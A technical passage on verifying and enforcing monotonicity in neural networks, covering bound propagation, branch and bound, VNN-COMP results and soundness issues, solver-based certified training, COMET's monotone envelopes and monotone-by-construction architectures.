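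2. A small front layer sorts a and b. It computes a − ReLU(a − b), which is the smaller of the two, and b + ReLU(a − b), which is the larger.
3. Two copies of the network with identical weights compute f(smaller, r) and f(larger, r).
4. A last layer subtracts the first output from the second.

The verifier then only has to prove that one number is never negative when each input stays within its limits. (Feeding the same r to both copies makes the correction to Boetius and Leue's printed formula that the first section described.)

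In the dipping network from the first section, with inputs a = 2 and b = 1.5, the front layer sorts the inputs into 1.5 and 2, the copies output 1 and 0.5, and the last layer outputs −0.5. So the property is invalid, and the sorted pair is the counterexample.

Boetius and Leue prove that the combined network satisfies the simple property exactly when the original network satisfies the pairwise one. The encoding therefore introduces no error of its own, and any verifier that accepts networks with branching connections can use it. Boetius and Leue suggest using α,β-CROWN but report no experiments. The encoding doubles the number of ReLUs, and a verifier can also lose information about how the two copies of the network relate.

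The old language could describe only one application of one network, so anyone proposing a pairwise property had to put both copies of the network in one file. The LinearizeNN benchmark needed a similar workaround for a condition that relates outputs to inputs. Its networks have an added connection that carries the inputs through to the output layer, where the property can refer to them.

### Linear bound propagation

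α,β-CROWN, whose development team is now based at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, finished first in the 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026 competitions. It combines linear bound propagation, a fast way to compute a safe lower limit on an output, with branch and bound. A small network from the previous section illustrates both:

h(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 2.5·ReLU(2x − 2) + 6·ReLU(x − 1.5), for x between 0 and 2.

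The property h(x) ≥ h(0) = 0 is true, but the two-step method returned "unknown". Star sets gave a lower bound of −0.75, which is too low to prove the property, and sampling could not find a violation because none exists.

Linear bound propagation starts with the range of values that each ReLU receives. The first receives x, which is never negative, so its output is x. The second receives values from −2 to 2 and the third from −1.5 to 0.5, so each could be on or off.

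The verifier then replaces each undecided ReLU with a straight line. For a lower limit on h, the line must lie above the ReLU if its weight is negative and below it if its weight is positive. The second unit has weight −2.5, and the upper line from the previous section, which simplifies to x, is suitable. The third has weight 6. A safe lower line is α(x − 1.5) for any α between 0 and 1, because such a line never rises above the ReLU. Adding the pieces gives

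h(x) ≥ 2x − 2.5x + 6α(x − 1.5) = (6α − 0.5)x − 9α.

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its minimum is at x = 0 or x = 2.

| α | Lower line for h(x) | Minimum on [0, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5x | −1 |
| 1/12 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 5.5x − 9 | −9 |

All three limits are correct, but the third is much too loose to be useful. α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that raises the limit. In this example, the best value of α gives the same limit as the star set, and the verifier doesn't have to solve a linear program.

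In a deep network, the verifier works backwards from the output. At each layer, it replaces the ReLUs with lines and rewrites the result in terms of the previous layer, until only the inputs remain. It finds the range of each hidden ReLU in the same way, using the layers that lead up to it. Graphics processors (GPUs) can do this quickly because the calculation is mostly matrix multiplication.

### Branch and bound

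A limit of −0.75 doesn't prove the property. The verifier now picks an undecided ReLU and treats "off" and "on" as separate cases. For the second unit of h, the cases are:

- **Off (x ≤ 1).** The unit contributes nothing. With α = 0, the lower line is 2x, which is never negative.
- **On (x ≥ 1).** The unit contributes exactly −2.5(2x − 2). The lower line becomes (6α − 3)x + 5 − 9α, and with α = 0.5 this equals 0.5 for every x.

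Both limits are zero or more, so the property holds. The third unit remains undecided in the second case, but the proof doesn't depend on when it switches on.

Neither calculation used the condition that defines its case, though that condition can tighten the bound. The β in the verifier's name refers to how the condition enters the bound. If α had stayed at 1 in the second case, the lower line would be 3x − 4, which has its minimum of −4 at x = 0, outside the case. Since 2x − 2 is never negative when the unit is on, the verifier can subtract β(2x − 2) for any β ≥ 0 and still have a valid lower bound. With β = 1.5, the line becomes −1 everywhere, which is the true minimum of 3x − 4 for x between 1 and 2. The verifier can adjust β along with α.

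If a case still has a negative lower bound, the verifier splits it again. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed, the network is linear there and the verifier can compute the minimum exactly, so a negative minimum gives a real counterexample. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks. Splitting on k undecided units can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, but the method is practical only because most cases are settled before every ReLU is fixed.

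α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, extra inequalities that exclude combinations no real input can produce. In the first section, a relaxation of the rising network minimised the slope 2z₁ − z₂, where each z runs from 0 (off) to 1 (on), and reached −2/3. The second unit of that network can be on only if the first is. Adding the inequality z₂ ≤ z₁ makes the slope at least z₁, and therefore at least 0, which proves monotonicity without any splitting.

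*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), includes the developers' description of a method that infers inequalities from cases the search has already closed. In 2025 the developers added a procedure that discards parts of the input range already proved safe. They say it cut running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

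Sigmoid units need different treatment because they are curved rather than piecewise linear. The verifier can split a sigmoid's input range into shorter pieces, and a straight line fits the curve better on each one. But no piece is exactly straight, so the completeness argument for ReLU networks doesn't apply.

### NNV's sequence from sampling to exact sets

NNV, the star-set verifier, used a different sequence in 2025. If its initial simulations found no violation, it computed a coarse star set that contained every possible output. If that was inconclusive, it computed a tighter one, and as a last resort it tried an exact analysis "when possible". Its developers chose the starting point for each benchmark according to the size of the network and its inputs.

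On h, only the exact analysis would settle the property. It would cut [0, 2] wherever a unit switches and compute the outputs on each piece:

| Range of x | h(x) | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2x | 0 to 2 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 5 − 3x | 0.5 to 2 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 3x − 4 | 0.5 to 2 |

The lowest output is 0, so the property holds. Exact analysis needed three pieces to show this, while branch and bound needed two cases. The gap can grow very large in a big network, because exact analysis tracks every unit that switches within the range, whereas branch and bound stops splitting a case once its bound is tight enough.

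Exact analysis provides more information in return, because NNV can use it to construct the complete set of counterexamples. For the network g in the previous section, whose output falls below zero near the end of the range, NNV would return every x above 5/3. An engineer could use that set to judge whether the violation affects inputs that real bearings produce.

### Competition rules

The organisers run all tools on cloud machines that cost the same to rent, and each team chooses between machines with more processor cores and machines with a GPU. Teams fix their settings before the final queries become public, but they may tune a tool separately for each benchmark. A tool's score on a benchmark is its points as a percentage of the best tool's points.

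A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time (150/160). In 2022, the penalty was 100 points, so the threshold was about 91%. The 2022 rules also gave 2 extra points to the fastest tool on each query and 1 to the second fastest. The 2024 and 2025 rules have no such bonus.

*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* lists eleven tools. MN-BaB from ETH Zurich and VeriNet from Imperial College London followed α,β-CROWN in the ranking, and neither took part in 2025. CGDTest, which uses gradient descent to search for inputs that satisfy given constraints, came fifth, ahead of the complete solver Marabou. This shows that a good search for counterexamples can score well when refutations and proofs earn the same points.

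### Results on the bearing-life networks

Collins-RUL-CNN had 62 queries in both 2025 and 2026. The table combines the 2025 results with those Ladner and colleagues report for July 2026. "Undecided" includes time-outs, errors and unknown verdicts, which the published totals do not separate.

| Tool | 2025 valid | 2025 invalid | 2025 undecided | 2026 valid | 2026 invalid | 2026 undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
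| α,β-CROWN | 39 | 23 | 0 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 39 | 23 | 0 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 23 | 0 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| nnenum | 39 | 23 | 0 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| NNV | 39 | 23 | 0 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| CORA | 39 | 23 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 19 | 15 | 28 | 1 | 17 | 44 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| n2v | – | – | – | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Agate | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 45 |

Agate also gave 17 wrong answers in 2026. No other tool gave a wrong answer on this benchmark in either year.

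The tools that decided every instance use different methods. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, adapts techniques from logic solvers to rule out combinations of on and off units. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, uses zonotopes. Developers at Stony Brook University built the newcomer Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second in the overall 2026 ranking.

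The number of violations probably changed between the years because the script drew new test windows. In both years the benchmark was so easy that it did not separate the leading tools. In 2026, SobolBox found all 17 violations using only sampling and optimisation, but proving the 45 valid properties required a verifier.

The results don't show how often the bearing networks violate monotonicity. More than a third of the 2025 properties were invalid, but the published totals combine all three property types. Some robustness properties disturb inputs by as much as 40%, so violations of those would be unsurprising. The detailed tables identify queries only by number, so separate counts would require matching the numbers to the property files in the public repository. However, six tools in 2025 and seven in 2026 decided every query, including every monotonicity query.

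Every answer arrived within its time limit. The limits for one benchmark could total at most six hours, so the limits for these queries averaged less than six minutes each. In 2025, startup overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum, a star-set verifier from Stony Brook, to 14.2 seconds for NNV.

Times on ACAS Xu, a benchmark of small collision-avoidance networks, give a rough idea of speed on other problems. On the benchmark's first query in 2025, nnenum took 1.4 seconds, α,β-CROWN 8.5 and NeuralSAT 18.1. α,β-CROWN had an overhead of 6 seconds, so start-up probably accounts for much of its time.

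### Results on NN4Sys and a new monotonicity benchmark

The 2025 edition of NN4Sys had 194 queries, and no tool found a violation in any of them.

| Tool | Valid | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 194 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 120 | 74 |
| SobolBox | 107 | 87 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 154 |
| nnenum | 22 | 172 |
| NNV | 17 | 177 |

CORA, a zonotope-based verifier from the Technical University of Munich, also lists NN4Sys among its benchmarks but has no entry in the results.

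These totals combine the monotonicity properties with the limits on prediction error. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties, including every monotonicity property. For the other tools, the totals don't show whether monotonicity was harder to prove than the error limits.

Several features of NN4Sys could explain the wide gap. Its largest networks have over a hundred times as many weights as the largest bearing network, and the cardinality and bitrate networks have relatively complicated structures. The sigmoid units are probably an obstacle for nnenum, which is designed for ReLU networks. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the benchmark, so it knew these networks well and had reason to support their operations. A perfect score on NN4Sys is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than one on the Collins networks, which came from an aircraft manufacturer.

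The 2026 competition added a monotonicity benchmark with 50 queries on 31 ACAS Xu networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five inputs describing the aircraft's state, and outputs a score for each of five possible turn advisories. The benchmark exists only in the new property language. PyRAT's developers say they added support for this language, and that PyRAT's relational zonotopes let it handle the new relations between inputs and networks, which pairwise properties rely on.

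α,β-CROWN scored 600 points across the six benchmarks in this part of the competition. Since each benchmark is worth at most 100, no tool earned more points than α,β-CROWN on the monotonicity queries. That doesn't mean it decided all of them, because scores are relative to the best tool.

### Why a valid verdict can be wrong

When a verifier reports that a property is violated, it returns an input that anyone can run through the network to confirm the violation. It usually returns nothing to check when it reports that the property holds, so the reliability of that result depends on the method, the software and the arithmetic.

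SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, reports "unsat" without a proof. It spreads samples evenly over the input range, improves the most extreme ones by optimisation, and treats the lowest and highest outputs it finds as the limits of the network's output. If those limits exclude a violation, it reports "unsat". Sampling underestimates the set of possible outputs, which can make a false property look true, whereas a relaxation overestimates it and can leave a true property undecided. The tool's developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

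The 2025 benchmark safeNLP, which has 1,080 queries on networks that classify sentences, shows the danger. α,β-CROWN found 647 violations there, and SobolBox found 215. When the organisers allowed a small numerical tolerance in checking counterexamples, 403 of SobolBox's answers counted as wrong, and its total for the benchmark was −54,170 points. On NN4Sys, where no tool found any violation, the same approach earned SobolBox 1,070 points and no penalties for 107 verdicts, which may all be correct but which it didn't prove.

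NNV also has a method with only probabilistic guarantees, which its developers added for large networks. They don't say where they used it in 2025. If they used it on CIFAR-100, an image-classification benchmark of 200 queries, that would help explain why NNV reported 190 valid properties there while α,β-CROWN proved 100. Under the tolerant check, 19 of NNV's answers on this benchmark were wrong.

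Software faults can affect sound methods too. In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou could return wrong verdicts on a benchmark of image-recognition networks. According to Brix and colleagues, Marabou passed these problems to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which could report that no solution existed when there should have been a counterexample. Because the error was in the last step of the calculation, a user would have seen an ordinary valid verdict.

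Agate's 17 wrong answers on the bearing networks came from a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples it submitted. The organisers caught all of them in their re-run. A similar bug in the code that declares a property valid could go unnoticed unless another tool found a counterexample.

The third source of error is floating-point arithmetic, in which computers round each result to a limited number of digits. In 2025, the organisers found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so it could violate a property on one machine but not on another. They published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted counterexamples within 0.000001 of a violation. With the tolerance, wrong answers across the main track rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox and from 2 to 20 for CORA. The results for the bearing networks and NN4Sys were the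 same under both rules.

A tolerance can also cause a correct proof to be marked wrong. PyRAT had no wrong answers under the exact rule and two under the tolerant one, both on an indoor robot vision benchmark. Its developers say it accounts for rounding error. PyRAT's verdicts may have been right if the counterexamples to those two answers missed an actual violation by less than the tolerance.

Monotonicity properties are especially sensitive to this because they often have no margin at the reference point. If the permitted shifts include zero, the reference point is itself a permitted input. It satisfies the property, but any tolerance could let it pass as a counterexample. The same is true of a pairwise property when the two inputs are equal. Under the 2026 rules, a tool that submitted such a counterexample to a true property would apparently still earn 10 points, although its answer could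 not count against another tool's proof. Proposers can avoid the problem by adding the margins suggested in the previous section, such as starting the shifts above zero. In the Collins description, "between 5% and 20%" could mean that shifts start at 5% or that they run from zero to a limit in that range.

### SoundnessBench

A tool that wrongly declares a property valid loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. Otherwise, it earns 10 points. The α,β-CROWN team created SoundnessBench to expose such errors. Its networks contain deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard searches, which follow the slope of the output towards a violation, are unlikely to find.

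All 50 properties in the 2025 edition were false, so every verdict of "valid" was wrong. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50. NeuralSAT found counterexamples to 30 but called 12 others valid, while CORA called 18 valid and found no counterexamples. Under the tolerant rule, NeuralSAT scored −1,500 points and CORA −2,700. Under the exact rule, their "valid" verdicts counted as correct, even though α,β-CROWN's counterexamples to the same properties did too. The competition could have avoided this contradiction by scoring against the known answers, which the organisers say they will consider in future.

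Both tools that failed this test had decided all 62 bearing-life queries in the same year, with the same verdict totals as the other four verifiers. The bearing verdicts are still well supported, because re-running the counterexamples confirms the invalid ones and six tools with varied methods agree on the valid ones. However, the tools are not fully independent, since α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use Gurobi for some calculations and a Gurobi fault could affect both. The NN4Sys verdicts are less well supported because the next-best tool left 74 of the benchmark's properties undecided.

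A team that knows every answer in a benchmark is "invalid" can exploit this by tuning its tool to keep searching for counterexamples and never attempt a proof. The 2026 description no longer says that all the properties are false, only that some contain hidden counterexamples. In that year's main track, even α,β-CROWN had one answer marked as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, and NeuralSAT had 94.

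Ladner and colleagues suggest, as a long-term goal, the more direct remedy of requiring tools to submit a proof with each "unsat" verdict. A program much simpler than the verifier could then check the proof step by step, as the organisers now check counterexamples by re-running them. NeuralSAT's developers have already published work on generating and checking such proofs.

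## Networks trained or corrected until they pass the check

The competition verifiers check a trained network without changing it, so an engineer whose network fails still lacks a monotone one. Two methods from 2020 use a solver to address this. Liu and colleagues retrain the network with a heavier penalty until its slopes pass a check. Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, let the network stay non-monotone and correct each of its predictions instead. Later designs guarantee monotonicity through their structure, so they need no solver if the engineer can choose the structure before training.

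### Encoding the slope as an integer program

In the MILP of Liu and colleagues, each ReLU has a variable z that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Let s be the weighted sum that the unit receives, and let l and u be the lowest and highest values of s over the input range, with l below zero and u above it. Two constraints tie z to s:

s ≤ u·z and s ≥ l·(1 − z).

If s is positive, the first constraint rules out z = 0. If s is negative, the second rules out z = 1.

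In a network with one hidden layer, the slope with respect to an input is the sum, over the hidden units, of each unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight times its z. That sum is linear in the z variables, so finding its minimum is a MILP. The solver minimises the slope for each input that should have a monotonic effect, and the network passes if the smallest result, U, is at least 0.

For the rising network from the first section, f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 1.5), the first sum runs from −1 to 1 and the second from −1.5 to 0.5. The constraints simplify to

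x − 1 ≤ z₁ ≤ x and 2x − 3 ≤ z₂ ≤ 2x/3,

and the solver minimises 2z₁ − z₂ for x between 0 and 2. There are four combinations to consider.

| z₁ | z₂ | Inputs that allow it | Slope 2z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | none | −1 |

The −1 from bounding each unit separately comes from the last row. The linear relaxation reached −2/3 because its constraints allow z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2/3 at x = 1. The exact program allows only the first three rows, so its minimum is 0, which proves the property.

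When s is exactly 0, the encoding allows either value of z. If the second unit also switched on at x = 1, the network would have slopes 0 and 1 and would be monotone. But at x = 1 the solver could set z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1 and return a slope of −1. This can happen only when several units switch at the same point, which is unlikely in a trained network. It can make the check reject a monotone network but never accept a non-monotone one.

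A reference-point property needs the output of each unit as well as its on/off state. Liu and colleagues encode the output y with four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ u·z and y ≤ s − l·(1 − z).

Setting z = 0 forces y to be 0, and z = 1 forces it to equal s. If z can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints give the same triangle that star sets use to enclose a ReLU. To check one person's record, the solver maximises the network's output over all records with lower values of the chosen features. If the maximum exceeds the output for the original record, the maximising input is a counterexample.

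### When an unfinished run is enough

MILP solvers use branch and bound, so even an unfinished run gives a lower bound on the smallest slope, and a bound of zero or more proves monotonicity. The solver may also have found a whole-number solution with a negative slope, which disproves monotonicity except in the coincidence described above.

Suppose we add the input to the rising network's output, giving f(x) + x, with slopes 1, 3 and 2. The relaxation would then give a lower bound of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 on the slope. Because this bound is positive, the solver would prove the property without splitting or finding the true minimum, which is 1.

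The original rising network has no such slack. Its smallest slope is exactly 0, so the proof needs a bound with no error at all. Splitting on z₂ achieves this in one step:

- With z₂ = 0, the slope is 2z₁, which is never negative.
- With z₂ = 1, x must be at least 1.5, so z₁ is at least 0.5 and the slope is at least 0.

The second bound is a correct lower bound, even though it relies on a unit that is half on, which no input produces. Splitting on z₁ first would be slower, because the case z₁ = 0 would still have a bound of −2/3 and need another split.

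### Deeper networks

With more hidden layers, the slope is a sum over paths from the input to the output, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is on. The formula therefore contains products of z variables. A MILP can't include a product directly, but it can replace z₁z₂ with a new variable p that satisfies p ≤ z₁, p ≤ z₂ and p ≥ z₁ + z₂ − 1. This takes one new variable for every path. A network with three hidden layers of 20 units has 20³ = 8,000 paths from each input, though Liu and colleagues write "more than 800". They expect solvers to be unable to finish such a problem within a time limit like an hour.

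One method cuts the network into blocks of two layers and checks each block separately. If no output of any block falls when the block's inputs rise, the whole network is monotone. However, a monotone network can still fail this check. For example, if one block outputs −x and the next flips the sign again, the network outputs x, but both blocks fail. To avoid such cases, training penalises violations in every block.

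The block check is stricter than necessary for a second reason. The verifier computes the range of each hidden value from the ranges in the previous block, and these ranges can include combinations that no real input produces. A later block then has to be monotone even for those combinations.

Liu and colleagues constrain only half of the units at the end of each block, so that inputs with no required direction are less restricted. They remove the connections from the monotone inputs to the unconstrained half. Single-layer blocks would be trivial to verify, since a layer is monotone exactly when its weights are non-negative, but this restriction on the weights would exclude many useful monotone functions.

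### Raising the penalty until the network passes

Training minimises the usual prediction error plus λ times a penalty R. For a network with one block, the penalty is

R(f) = the average over random inputs of Σ max(0, −∂f/∂x_ℓ)²,

where the sum runs over the inputs that should act monotonically. The first round uses λ = 1. After training, the solver computes U, or a lower bound on it, for each block. If any block fails, the procedure multiplies λ by 10 and trains again.

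The random inputs come from the whole permitted range, so the penalty can apply to violations between the recorded data points. Each training step uses 1,024 fresh inputs. In the narrow-dip network, where 0.5% of the range has a negative slope, about five of these would land in the dip at every step. A violation that filled a millionth of the range would be sampled about once in a thousand steps, so the solver is still needed to find violations that the samples miss.

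Networks trained with this penalty always ended up with U slightly below zero, because the penalty vanishes once a slope reaches 0 and nothing pushes the slope higher. Liu and colleagues say they solved this with a small positive constant b, but their printed formula, max(b, −∂f/∂x_ℓ)², becomes constant once the slope rises to −b, which is still negative. They presumably meant something like max(0, b − ∂f/∂x_ℓ)², which pushes the slope up until it reaches b. A positive margin also makes the proof easier, since a slightly loose lower bound can then still be above zero.

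The loop is not guaranteed to end with an accurate network. In the two examples that Liu and colleagues plot, U generally rose with λ, but a large λ could make training fail until they lowered the learning rate. If a network passes, the monotonicity guarantee covers its whole input range, however it was trained.

A simpler test would not have accepted the networks that passed. That test checks whether the product of the weights along every path from a monotone input is non-negative, which guarantees monotonicity without a solver. In one of the trained networks, 42,972 of 100,000 paths had a negative product, but the positive paths outweighed them at every input, which only a check on their whole sum could establish.

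On COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, checking a two-layer network with 100 hidden units took less than 4 seconds on a computer with 48 processor cores. Across four datasets, the certified networks were at least as accurate as earlier monotone models. On COMPAS, they classified 68.8% of test cases correctly, compared with 67.9% for deep lattice networks, an earlier design that interpolates between values in a constrained grid. On the one regression task, predicting the number of comments on blog posts, their typical error was 0.158, compared with 0.161 for deep lattice networks.

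### Visiting every linear piece

A solver that finds U reports the worst slope and one place where it occurs. An engineer who also wants to know where else the network fails can use the algorithm described in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, which lists every linear piece in the chosen region.

The algorithm records each piece as a string of digits, 1 for each unit that is on and 0 for each that is off. It starts with the string for one input and flips one digit at a time. For each new string, a linear program determines whether any input in the region produces it. If one does, the algorithm adds the string to a queue and later flips its digits too. The paper proves that this search reaches every piece.

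On the dipping network, f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − 3·ReLU(x − 1.5), the search might start at x = 0.5, where the string is 00. It would proceed as follows:

1. Flipping the first digit gives 10, which inputs from 1 to 1.5 produce.
2. Flipping the second digit gives 01, which would need x to be below 1 and above 1.5, so the algorithm discards it.
3. Flipping the second digit of 10 gives 11, which inputs from 1.5 to 2 produce.

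The slopes on the three pieces are 0, 2 and −1. The network therefore violates monotonicity everywhere between 1.5 and 2 and nowhere else.

The number of possible strings doubles with each added unit, but most strings correspond to no input. One example in the paper has two inputs and 20 hidden units, which allows more than a million strings, yet the network has only 91 pieces in the square studied. In a smaller region, many units never switch, so the algorithm identifies them at the start and does not flip their digits. For networks with several hidden layers, the algorithm lists the pieces created by the first layer and then searches for subdivisions within each one.

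The computation required still rises quickly with the size of the region. For one safety property of the ACAS Xu networks, finding most of the violating networks took about 10,000 pieces. Branch and bound can dismiss a large group of pieces with a single bound, so it is usually the better choice when a yes-or-no answer is enough. It can also measure how much of the input space violates monotonicity, as a study of aeronautical surrogate models does with MILP.

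### Correcting predictions with a monotone envelope

Sivaraman and colleagues start with an ordinary trained network f and replace its output with a monotone envelope. They define two, for an output that should rise:

- The upper envelope at x is the largest value of f(x′) over all permitted x′ ≤ x.
- The lower envelope at x is the smallest value of f(x′) over all permitted x′ ≥ x.

Only the chosen features move, and x itself counts as one of the candidates. On the dipping network, the corrections look like this:

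| x | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Upper envelope | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower envelope | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The upper envelope can't fall as x rises, because raising x only adds candidates to the maximum. The lower envelope can't fall either, because raising x only removes candidates from the minimum. The guarantee holds for any function f, however far the original network is from monotone.

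The guarantee holds only if every prediction uses the same envelope. Taking the upper value of 1 at x = 1.5 and the lower value of 0.5 at x = 2 would bring the violation back. Sivaraman and colleagues choose whichever envelope has the smaller error on the training data. Engineers predicting a bearing's life might prefer the lower envelope even if its training error is larger, because it never predicts a longer life than the original network.

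When several features are monotone, the search must vary them together. Suppose a solver varied one feature at a time and took the larger result. For the point (3, 5), it might find the highest value at (3, 3). For (7, 5), it could miss (3, 3), because reaching that point means lowering both features. The corrected output could then be lower at (7, 5) than at (3, 5), so the envelope would not be monotone. A joint search avoids this because its candidates for (7, 5) include (3, 3).

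Their tool, COMET, computes the envelope only at the points where a prediction is needed. For each prediction, it sends one query to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether logical statements involving arithmetic can all be true. The query describes each ReLU, with input s and output y, by two rules: if s > 0 then y = s, and if s ≤ 0 then y = 0. The solver looks for the permitted input with the most extreme output. Like a reference-point check, this is much easier than searching for a violating pair.

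On Auto MPG, a dataset for predicting the fuel economy of cars, the correction added a few seconds to each prediction. Finding the worst violating pair for a single feature took 48.29 minutes. These networks had only 12 hidden units in each layer, and the time per prediction grew with network size. If the solver stopped before finding the maximum, the corrected prediction would lose its guarantee. A delay of seconds would matter little for maintenance planning, but the public bearing-life networks have at least 60,000 weights, so their delay would probably be longer.

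Many test points needed correction. On Auto MPG, fuel economy should fall as weight, engine displacement and horsepower rise. For about 55% of test cars, the solver found another permitted input whose prediction, compared with the car's, broke this rule. On a heart-disease dataset, it found violations for 99% of test points. The envelopes were still almost as accurate as the original networks.

### Retraining on the counterexamples

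COMET can also use counterexamples to improve the network itself. For each training point, the solver finds the two inputs that most violate monotonicity, one from below and one from above. These inputs have no recorded outcomes, so COMET must generate labels for them. In regression tasks, it averages the network's predictions at the training point and its counterexamples, then assigns this average to all of them.

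Suppose x = 1.5 is a training point for the dipping network. The worst counterexample above it is x = 2, and there is none below. The network predicts 1 at x = 1.5 and 0.5 at x = 2, so both points get the average, 0.75, as their label. Training on these labels would flatten the dip.

Forty rounds of retraining reduced the number of test points with counterexamples by 62% on average. On one task, no test points with counterexamples remained, but this doesn't prove that other inputs have none. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore still apply the envelope after retraining.

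The retrained and corrected model had a mean squared error of 8.81 on Auto MPG with all three monotone features, compared with 9.33 for the original network. That difference is small compared with the standard deviation across test splits, which was 1.81 for the corrected model and 3.22 for the original. The improvement was larger on Boston house prices, where the error fell from 14.37 to 11.07 when the model used the rule that prices fall as the crime rate rises. However, putting too much weight on monotonicity was harmful, as choosing the retrained model with the fewest counterexamples gave a higher error than putting an envelope around the original network.

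### Bounding slopes in larger networks

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, extended linear bound propagation from outputs to slopes. Calculating a slope backwards through the network involves multiplying the slope J from the later layers by a factor between 0 and 1 at every undecided ReLU. If J lies between −1.5 and 1.5, an interval method bounds the product by the same two numbers whatever J is. Shi and colleagues use lines instead:

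0.5J − 0.75 ≤ product ≤ 0.5J + 0.75.

When J is 1.5, the lower limit is 0 instead of −1.5. The lines keep part of the relationship between the product and J, so less error builds up from layer to layer. If the result is still too loose, the method tightens it with branch and bound.

Their main experiments measured how steep a network can be, which requires bounds on the same slopes. On a small three-layer network with 32 units per layer, an exact integer program took 16 seconds. With 64 units per layer, it reached the 1,000-second time limit with an upper bound of 102.64. Bound propagation found a tighter bound of 17.45 in about 6 seconds.

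Shi and colleagues also tested monotonicity on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they varied one feature over its full range and held the others fixed. They proved that the predicted chance of a high income rose with weekly working hours for 98 people, with education for 58 and with age for 40. The older interval method proved this for 95, 55 and 32. For capital gains, the new method proved this for only 5 people. Shi and colleagues conclude that the network learned little monotonicity for this feature, but some of the other 95 cases could be monotone with bounds too loose to prove it.

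Networks with smooth units such as sigmoids need another approach, because their slopes change continuously. Liu and colleagues suggest dividing the range of each unit's input into short intervals and replacing the unit's slope on each interval with its smallest or largest value there. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) instead limits how quickly the network's slope can change. If the slope is d at one point and can't change by more than L per unit of distance, it stays non-negative within a distance of d/L. Enough such points can cover the whole input range. The method works on networks already trained without constraints, but a point with a slope near zero covers very little of the range.

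### Networks that are monotone by construction

A network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease. Checking the weights only requires reading their signs. But with ordinary ReLUs, such a network is also convex, so its slope never decreases as an input rises. The rising network has slopes 0, 2 and 1. It is monotone, but no ReLU network with non-negative weights can reproduce it because its slope drops from 2 to 1.

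Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that alternating two kinds of unit removes this limitation. One is the ReLU, and the other is its reflection, −ReLU(−s), which passes negative sums through and outputs 0 for positive ones. Four layers are then enough to approximate any monotone function. The rising network, for example, becomes

f(x) = y + min(y, 0.5), where y = ReLU(x − 1).

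The term min(y, 0.5) is a reflected ReLU applied to y − 0.5, with 0.5 added back. Every weight is now positive, so the monotonicity that interval bounds could not prove is obvious from the formula.

Rounding can undermine a verifier's proof but not this kind of guarantee, because rounding two numbers never reverses their order. Sums and products with non-negative weights therefore stay in order too, provided the computer performs the same operations in the same sequence for both inputs.

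Other designs achieve the same guarantee. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) limits how steeply a network's output can change and adds a term that rises at least that steeply, so the total can't fall. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses networks that learn a separate curve for each connection, and writes the curves' parameters in a form that keeps every curve rising, whatever values training chooses. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) introduces a network in which every step preserves order. Each branch takes the largest of several sums with non-negative weights and passes it through a monotone function, and the network outputs the smallest result across the branches.

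The table compares the 2020 methods with two of the later designs. The 2020 figures are for Liu and colleagues' certified networks on the first three datasets and for COMET on the last two.

| Dataset and measure | 2020 method | *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* | Sartor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, accuracy | 68.8% | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| Blog comments, error | 0.158 | 0.160 | 0.149 |
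| Loan default, accuracy | 65.2% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Auto MPG, squared error | 8.81 | 7.58 | 7.34 |
| Heart disease, accuracy | 86% | 89.6% | 94% |

The figures come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little. The difference in size is clearer, with 37 parameters in the COMPAS network from *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* and 23,112 in the certified network.

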